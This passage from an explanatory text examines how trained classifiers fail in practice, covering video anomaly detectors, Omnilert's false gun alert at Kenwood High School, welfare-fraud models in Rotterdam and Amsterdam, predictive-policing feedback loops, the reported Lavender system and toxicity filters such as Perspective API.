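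The detector was deliberately simple. It converted each frame into a list of numbers summarising its content, using an image network that other researchers had trained. It stored the lists for the normal training frames and compared each test frame's list with the five most similar ones. The anomaly score was one minus the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, so frames unlike anything in the normal footage scored high. Rashidi ran every pairing of training and test dataset with four image networks, for a total of 64 tests.

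The average AUC was 0.704 when training and test footage came from the same dataset and 0.499 when they came from different ones. The table gives the average over the four networks for each pairing, calculated from the published results.

| Normal footage from | AUC on Ped1 | AUC on Ped2 | AUC on Avenue | AUC on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Ped2 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
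| Avenue | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that normal frames tended to get higher anomaly scores than anomalous ones. This happened when a detector trained on either San Diego walkway was tested on ShanghaiTech. Rashidi attributes this to the detector having learned the background. The detector summarises the whole frame, including the paving, the trees and the camera angle as well as the people, so a frame from a new campus is far from every stored frame whether or not it contains a cyclist.

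Moving the threshold would not fix this. AUC depends only on how the frames in a test set rank against one another, so it would have stayed high if the unfamiliar background had added the same amount to every score. AUC fell to chance because differences between frames that had nothing to do with the anomalies affected the scores more than the anomalies did.

Rashidi also set the threshold low enough to catch 90% of anomalous frames and counted the false alarms, assuming ten frames per second. The median was 26,406 falsely flagged frames an hour on the same dataset and 32,456 on others. A guard would not get a separate alarm for each frame, since a single event can fill hundreds of them. At 36,000 frames an hour, the detector flagged about 73% of normal frames on the same dataset and 90% on others, where random scores would have done as well.

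DINOv2, the strongest of the four image networks on familiar footage, had the lowest average on unfamiliar footage (0.490), while ResNet-50, the weakest on familiar footage, had the highest (0.511). Rashidi concludes that higher-quality features transfer less well to new scenes. Four networks and a difference of 0.02 are weak evidence for that, but better features clearly didn't fix the poor performance on unfamiliar footage. More varied training footage may have helped a little. Detectors trained on ShanghaiTech averaged 0.56 on the other datasets, compared with 0.43 to 0.51 for those trained on the three single-scene datasets.

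The scoring method made almost no difference. On three of the datasets, Rashidi replaced the distance to the five nearest frames with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a frame lies from the average normal frame, adjusted for how much normal frames vary in each direction. AUC still fell from 0.704 on familiar footage to 0.497 on unfamiliar footage. But both methods used the same summaries of still frames, which carry little information about movement, and even on familiar footage their AUC was well below that of specialised systems. Rashidi did not test systems trained end to end on video, which might transfer better.

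### Whether normality belongs to a place

One response is to train a detector to ignore the background. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRCL*, describe a system in which one network encodes a short clip, another encodes the background alone, and training removes the background's contribution from the result. They report better detection than conventional methods on footage of several scenes, and stable performance with half the training data.

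However, whether an event is abnormal sometimes depends on where it happens. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, point out that a parked car is normal in some spots along a street and abnormal in others. A fight is normal in a boxing ring but abnormal in the audience. Sometimes a model needs to account for the specific location, not just the type of surroundings. People may cross one patch of grass every day and never cross another, and a model that detects only that someone is walking on grass has to treat both alike.

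Mumcu and colleagues conclude that a system has to watch a scene to learn what is normal there, and has to track where in the scene each activity takes place. They reviewed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from major conferences in 2024 and 2025. All of them focused mainly on methods for many scenes, and none modelled what is normal at each location. Sixteen relied on what a language model already treated as normal.

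To test the argument, Mumcu and colleagues ran four general methods on Street Scene, a dataset showing a single street where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. These methods had published AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 on UCF-Crime, a collection of videos from many places showing events such as burglary, arson and fighting. On Street Scene, the three that use pretrained models without further training scored 0.49, 0.53 and 0.56. The fourth, VERA, labelled every frame normal, even though its training had included all the anomalous videos from the test set. Mumcu and colleagues report its AUC as 0, but by the usual definition a detector that gives every frame the same score has an AUC of 0.5, so VERA's result is better read as equivalent to guessing than as worse.

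Two methods that had learned from normal footage of the street reached 0.67. The advantage is real but modest, and the comparison was not independent, because Jones helped create Street Scene and the four researchers who wrote the paper also developed MLLM-EVAD, one of the two winning methods. The three training-free methods were given no footage of the street beforehand. The experiment therefore supports the claim that local data helps, but it cannot show how well a general model would do if given the same footage or a written list of local rules.

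The practical case for general models is strong because they need no retraining for each camera. Without them, a school district with thousands of cameras would have to record normal footage from each one and check that nothing bad happened during the recording. Mumcu and colleagues accept that general models work well for common events such as fights, burglaries and falls. Scene-specific models also treat whatever is frequent as acceptable. If delivery vans block a fire exit every morning, a scene-specific model will learn to treat them as normal, whereas a general model with a concept of a blocked exit could still flag them.

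Separating the two failures resolves much of the disagreement. Ped1 and Ped2 come from the same university and count the same objects as anomalies, so a bike on the path is an anomaly in both. Rashidi's detector failed there because of the background, and a general model that recognises bikes could avoid that failure. The correct label for the parked car, however, depends on the location, and footage from other streets cannot show where parking is allowed on this one. A system can use a general model to describe events and local footage to learn which are normal, as MLLM-EVAD does with a language model's descriptions of activity.

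According to the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, a law of May 2023 allowed algorithms to analyse surveillance video in real time to help secure the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, in an experiment that ended on 31 March 2025. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part, and an independent evaluation committee reported to parliament.

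The users unanimously praised the technology, but the Sénat, France's upper house, found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and blamed the conditions of the trial. User satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy because operators will seldom learn of events that both the software and the staff missed. According to a later report of the Assemblée nationale, a bill for the 2030 Winter Games takes up the experiment again. This may give France better evidence.

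### The alert at Kenwood High School

A gun in a student's hand is a threat in any school, so gun detectors mostly don't need to learn what is normal in a particular place. They need labelled pictures of guns, as well as pictures of harmless objects that look like guns on a distant camera.

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, began using Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023. It searches images from the district's 9,500 cameras for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner. If an object's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the images and decide whether to forward them to school safety staff, who either cancel the alert or validate it, which means notifying the police.

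On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

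The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Simpson (2026) recounts their description of the police response in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

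#### What the software reacted to

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. The hand was near hip or pocket level and held an object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) states that the object's reflective surface also contributed, and a company spokesperson likewise blamed the lighting on the bag.

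A classifier trained on pictures of people holding guns could plausibly learn to associate guns with a hand at the hip and something shiny protruding from it, because the hand and the gun appear together in those pictures. It is unknown whether this happened at Kenwood. Neither the Banner's account of the inspector general's report nor the students' lawyers' summary of the case describes the images that Omnilert used for training. Neither gives the number that showed people holding phones, wallets or snacks, or the number that came from school cameras in the evening. Without that information, one cannot tell whether the training data lacked such cases or the image was too poor for any model to judge.

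The inspector general also concluded that the system "did not show any bias", since it responds to moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That design does not rule out bias, because a model that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if dark objects are harder to separate from dark skin in poor light. Testing for bias would require comparing false-alert rates across groups of students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubted the technology's reliability for dark-skinned people and also questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

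#### The score and the threshold

The software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, according to the lawsuit. If, for example, half of a classifier's training examples showed guns, but only one in 10,000 of the objects it examines in schools is a gun, a score of 90% would mean a real probability of about 0.09%.

The inspector general's figures are consistent with a large gap of this kind. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both percentages cover the same alerts, the monitors forwarded about 100 of every 2,500 flagged objects, and fewer than one of those required a call.

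The lawsuit describes this as a false-positive rate of over 99%. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. The figure also describes precision rather than the false-positive rate, which may have been tiny. District staff received thousands of alerts in the two years. If they received 4,000, the software flagged about 100,000 objects, or roughly one per camera every ten weeks.

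Omnilert could have prevented the Kenwood alert by setting its threshold above 90%, at the risk of missing more real guns. A vendor that fears missing a school shooter has good reason to keep the threshold low and pay people to review the alerts. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for that monitoring.

#### How a cancelled alert brought the police

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. The company's own monitors wrongly forwarded the image, but school and police reviewers corrected the error within two minutes. Neither the training data nor the threshold therefore explains why armed officers came 17 minutes later.

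Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Most administrators get these messages only for information, and the principal was not supposed to decide on a response. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message, and the principal reported noticing it only after the police had cleared the grounds. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says in *Omnilert*, its page on the lawsuit, that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. The report that reached patrol officers described a person with a weapon, although the image was doubtful.

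Staff training was limited. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance records. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers, which would probably have prevented the police response in this case.

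Still, the human failure depends partly on the software's precision. Suppose each recipient overlooks a cancellation once in 10,000 alerts. If a thousand false alerts each go to fifteen people, they will produce 1.5 such mistakes on average. Better procedures reduce the chance of a mistake per alert, while better training data or a higher threshold reduces the number of false alerts.

Eighteen days later, on 7 November 2025, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School in the same district. Officers moved students to a supervised area but found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

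### A missed handgun and a Wi-Fi detector

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun that its software allegedly failed to detect. In January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. Matthews reports that the complaint alleges the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has found these claims to be true.

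If these accounts are correct, Antioch and Kenwood show opposite errors, but lowering the threshold might not have prevented the miss. A lower threshold helps when the software gives a visible gun a middling score. Neither a lower threshold nor more training pictures of clearly visible guns would help when the gun is under a coat or too small in the picture to stand out from the hand.

Some companies have therefore turned to sensors that might detect hidden weapons. CurvePoint, a spinout of Carnegie Mellon University, makes Wi-AI, a system that measures how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals near a school entrance. Software then looks for patterns associated with weapons. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was one of several schools that agreed to help train the system, and hoped it would reach 95% accuracy and become the school's main security system. By November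 2026 the school had switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The system kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said its accuracy was "not near 95%".

The system collected training data at the school itself, so a lack of local data cannot be the whole explanation. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed environmental conditions that affect the signal's reliability and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. Another possibility is that a metal bottle and a pistol disturb radio waves so similarly that the measurements cannot be used to tell them apart, in which case more examples would help little.

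The 95% accuracy target was itself low for screening students. If it meant that one harmless student in 20 set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 50 of them every morning. Hempfield will get a refund and is keeping its older walk-through weapons detector for now.

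## Fraud, crime and targeting scores learned from past suspicion

Anyone can label a photograph of a gun by looking at it, but a welfare office can't tell who has broken its rules without investigating. It chooses some recipients to investigate and knows the outcomes only for them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, a term that D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

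D'Amour met the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company knew whether someone would repay only if a loan officer had approved the loan. It could therefore test a model stricter than its officers by checking whether the borrowers the model would have refused had defaulted, but it could not test a more generous model this way. Suppose the officers refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, and a model would have lent to 100 of those 300. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 might have defaulted, and the company could not narrow that range using the records of the 700 approved borrowers without further assumptions.

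A welfare office has the opposite gap, since it lacks outcomes for the people it left alone. The gap affects training as well as testing. If x stands for the recorded facts about a person, the office wants to know P(breach | x), but its records can only show

P(breach | x, investigated)

The two are equal if, among people with the same recorded facts, those investigated are as likely to have broken the rules as those not investigated. Suppose 20% of both men and women on benefits break a rule. The office checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 breaches. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, half of which are right, and finds 500. A model trained on these 2,000 cases will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, although every label is correct.

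Past suspicion can also lower a group's scores. If the office had checked every young man in one district on a weak hunch, it would have found few breaches, and the model would have learned to score young men there as low risk. Whether a group's scores are too high or too low depends on how good the grounds for investigation were, which the training records may not show.

A common remedy for unrepresentative samples is to give more weight to under-represented kinds of people. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of person nobody has investigated. They propose instead using cases on which experts decide consistently, though this risks teaching the model any prejudice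 the experts share.

The problem is harder when the decision-maker acts on information missing from the records, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range for an algorithm's performance in that situation. An exact figure also requires assuming that selection depended only on the recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of receiving a label. Investigating a random sample satisfies both assumptions, but it subjects people nobody suspects to intrusive checks.

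### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people each year. Some had to show bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited the homes of others and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

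Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model and its source code. Rotterdam refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of some charts it sent. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their findings in March 2023.

#### Who was in the records

The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article. The city had chosen some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some by category, such as all men in one postcode. Once the model was in use, the city also used its scores to choose whom to investigate. It built a new model every year from the latest investigations, so each year's model helped to choose the examples for the next.

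About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of those the city investigated at random. This difference alone would not necessarily have changed who was selected, because the city investigated the people with the highest scores rather than everyone above a fixed score. Combining data on people who had been chosen for investigation in different ways could have changed it, as in the example of men checked at random and women checked after tips. Rotterdam declined to say how it had chosen each person, so outsiders cannot tell which groups' scores were too high or too low.

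The dataset included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. Even so, age was the most influential variable, with nearly three times the effect of the next, and the youngest people received the highest scores. The city's *Re-examining benefit recipients* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register states that the algorithm did not process age. But Lighthouse Reports' evidence is stronger, because it had the model itself and tested how scores moved when it changed people's ages.

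The label was also crude, because it did not distinguish late or mistaken forms from deliberate fraud. People with weak Dutch may misunderstand the reporting rules, so a model trained on this label might give them higher risk scores, which officials could then read as a sign of dishonesty.

#### What moved the score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It had 500 trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a person's data, and it combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Of the 315 variables available to the trees, about 20 concerned language and 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, including of people's appearance. The software recorded any written comment as 1 and no comment as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

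Lighthouse Reports tested individual variables by making two copies of the training data that differed only in the variable being tested. To test gender, it made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. It counted a person as flagged if their score fell within the range of the top tenth of scores in the original data. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men. When the copies differed in command of Dutch, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. Changing several variables together had larger effects. The model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

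WIRED showed how far such changes moved a person on the city's list. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, counting from the lowest risk, and people ranked above about 27,000 were likely to face investigation. Changing the person's gender to female added 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134, the recent end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Together, the four changes raised the rank to about 28,700. These ranks are estimates because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the scores of the city's 30,000 recipients from an average and a standard deviation.

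The tests establish that gender and language themselves raised people's scores, but not whether women or people with weak Dutch broke the rules more often. The city withheld the outcomes for each group. Only the outcomes for people the city had picked at random could have settled that question, because the others reflect its choice of whom to investigate.

#### How well it worked

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If that meant 50% more breaches per investigation, and random checks find 21 per 100, the model would have found about 32 per 100. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, reviewed the city's curve of detections against false positives, which lay only slightly above the line for guessing, and called the model "essentially random guessing". The model could still have done modestly better than chance among the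 people it scored highest, but that gain is small for a system that used 315 facts about each person.

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the model's variables four times to try to remove bias. Accounts of when it stopped using the model range from mid-2021 to early 2022, all before the investigation appeared. It then tried to develop a better model but gave up because it could not rule out that variables such as language skills were proxies for nationality or origin. The register lists the algorithm as out of use. The city has not given up algorithms in general, and *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) sets out rules for their responsible use across the municipality.

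### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid this kind of bias. Smart Check assessed new applications for welfare, not people already receiving it. Caseworkers normally decide which applications look doubtful enough to send to an investigator, and the model was to take over that decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications.

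The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact contributed to a score. It used only 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid facts like postcodes that could stand in for them.

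The training label recorded whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted staff interpreted subjectively. More than half of the training examples were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

#### Choosing a measure of fairness

The team tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the totals for different groups. The table shows the results by nationality.

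| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that, in the experts' judgement, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others deserved investigation. When these shares differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot be fair by all these measures at once.

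Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as Westerners. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers had made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their errors.

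#### Reweighting the examples

To reduce the bias by nationality, the team changed the weight of each training example. It gave Westerners more weight and non-Westerners less among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, and did the opposite among the other applicants.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 applicants from each group, and 400 Westerners and 600 non-Westerners have the label. Counting each labelled Westerner as 1.25 people and each labelled non-Westerner as 0.83 gives about 500 in each group. Swapping these weights for the unlabelled applicants also gives about 500 in each group. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains nothing from using a fact that is only a proxy for nationality.

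Reweighting removes an error if the original difference came from biased labels or biased selection, but it removes information if the difference was real. Past investigations alone are not enough to tell which is true.

On the test applications, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

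#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applications, which needed investigation far less often than those in the training data. If 7% of real applications needed investigation and nothing else had changed, an application scoring 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of needing it.

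The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications produce fairly few wrong flags in each group. A larger trial might have distinguished these explanations, but it would have exposed more people to mistaken investigations.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

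Critics had objected to the project itself as well as its results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. He also rejected using past behaviour to judge what people will do, and suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

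Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling Smart Check returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. This is a fair criticism of cancellation as a way to reduce bias, but a weaker argument for using the model, which by the end was no better than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. In 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page still listed Smart Check as out of use, alongside the city's original argument that it would treat most groups more equally.

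### Patrols and crime records

Rotterdam's data at least included investigations that found nothing, so a model could estimate how often an investigation finds something. Crime records usually contain only incidents, so a district with twice as many recorded drug offences as another may have twice as much drug crime or twice as many patrols.

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. The best-known system, PredPol, uses mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It gives each area a constant background crime rate and raises its prediction after every recorded incident by an amount that fades with time. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of the true crime rates.

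*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each past incident is a ball in an urn, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. A district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of the recorded incidents, and the officer can add records only for the district patrolled that day.

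#### Why the records diverge

Suppose first that the two districts have identical crime rates. The officer will never learn this from the daily patrols. The district with more balls gets more patrols and so more new balls, which on average keeps its share of the balls the same. Chance pushes the share up or down until it settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the starting numbers. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, A's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. If a fair coin toss had decided where the officer went each day, the officer would have learned the true rates.

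Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time. The table shows what happens on average, starting with 100 records in each district and updating patrol shares every 2,000 days to keep the arithmetic short.

| Days elapsed | Records in A | Records in B | Share of next patrols sent to B |
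|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 210 | 51.2% |
| 4,000 | 298 | 323 | 52.0% |
| 6,000 | 394 | 437 | 52.6% |

B's share of patrols passes the correct value of 52.4% and keeps rising, because B still yields more crimes per patrol than A. B's share of new records is therefore higher than its share of old ones, and this remains true at 60% or 90%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%, even though A has nearly as much crime.

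"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Leaving chance aside, A's records grow as the 10/11th power of B's, so from an equal start, B's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold before A's share fell to a third. The� shift is faster when crime rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. In a simulation based on two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues gave every record a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's focus on recent data. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the district with more crime, which should have received 56.7% of them.

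Residents' crime reports also enter the records. They don't depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop a great deal. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is off by only about three percentage points.

The assumption about reporting is optimistic, however. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Akpinar and colleagues on simulated crime in Bogotá. Software trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

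#### The correction

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before they are fed into the software. The chance of keeping an incident equals the share of patrols that went to the other district. Suppose districts A and B both have a 10% crime rate, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves nine from each, which matches the equal crime rates.

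In general, if p is A's share of patrols and the crime rates are a and b, the expected additions per day are

A: p × a × (1 − p)  
B: (1 − p) × b × p

Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p), so new records arrive in the ratio a to b. Giving more weight to incidents in districts that officers rarely visit would have a similar effect without discarding data, and survey statisticians have long used such weights. No reported crimes need to be discarded, but the software must count every one, whether or not an officer visited that day.

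The correction changes the software's inputs, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. With the correction, PredPol's simulated patrols in Oakland fluctuated around the correct share. But it cannot account for differences in how easily officers discover crime. If officers search more people per patrol in A than in B, they will record more crime per visit in A even if the crime rates are the same, and the corrected software will treat A as having more crime.

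#### Evidence from cities

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham and colleagues found that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when human analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. As Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. It also could not detect a bias that the analysts and the algorithm shared.

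Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared predictive policing with hot-spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to areas with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the loop sent a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods. The loop amplifies whatever imbalance a city's records contain, and that imbalance cannot be inferred from another city's records.

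### Lavender

The most serious use of such scores would be to choose people to kill. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described an Israeli army system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The account relies on unnamed sources, so its details are allegations. The Guardian's use of the same testimony is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

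*‘Lavender’* cites sources who said the system was designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. They said it listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. A passage quoted by Longreads (2024) alleges that officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Conversation summarises a further allegation that another system alerted the army when marked people returned home, often to their families.

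If the description is accurate, the review could catch the system's mistake when it marked a woman, but not when it marked a male civilian. It would also have produced almost no new information about the system's errors. A welfare investigator may find that a person with a high risk score did nothing wrong, but an air strike does not reveal whether the person it killed was a militant. If an army recorded each approved target as a confirmed militant and trained its model on those records, the model would learn to repeat its earlier classifications, including the mistaken ones.

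## Hate-speech and toxicity filters

A moderator can label a comment just by reading it, so developers of toxicity filters don't have the welfare offices' problem of missing outcomes. But readers disagree about what is offensive, and the same words can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend. What a filter flags as abuse therefore depends on which comments its developers collected and whom they asked to label them.

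The most influential filter is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Researchers used it to study online abuse and to remove toxic text from the training data of language models. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

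### From ratings to scores

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Jigsaw trained one such classifier. Human raters labelled 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. A comment counted as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The researchers then trained a neural network on these comments without giving it a list of insults, so it had to learn from the labels which words and phrases go with toxicity.

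Small choices in labelling and scaling change what a toxicity score means. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason. Jigsaw also scaled Perspective's scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, so the scores overstate the probability of toxicity on a forum where toxic comments are rarer.

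Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without publishing version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The name of a minority group appears in 100 of them, and 50 of those are toxic. The word therefore occurs in 5% of toxic comments but only 0.56% of harmless ones, which makes it nine times as common in toxic comments. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds of toxicity by nine whenever it finds the word:

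odds(toxic | word) = odds(toxic) × P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless) = 1/9 × 9 = 1

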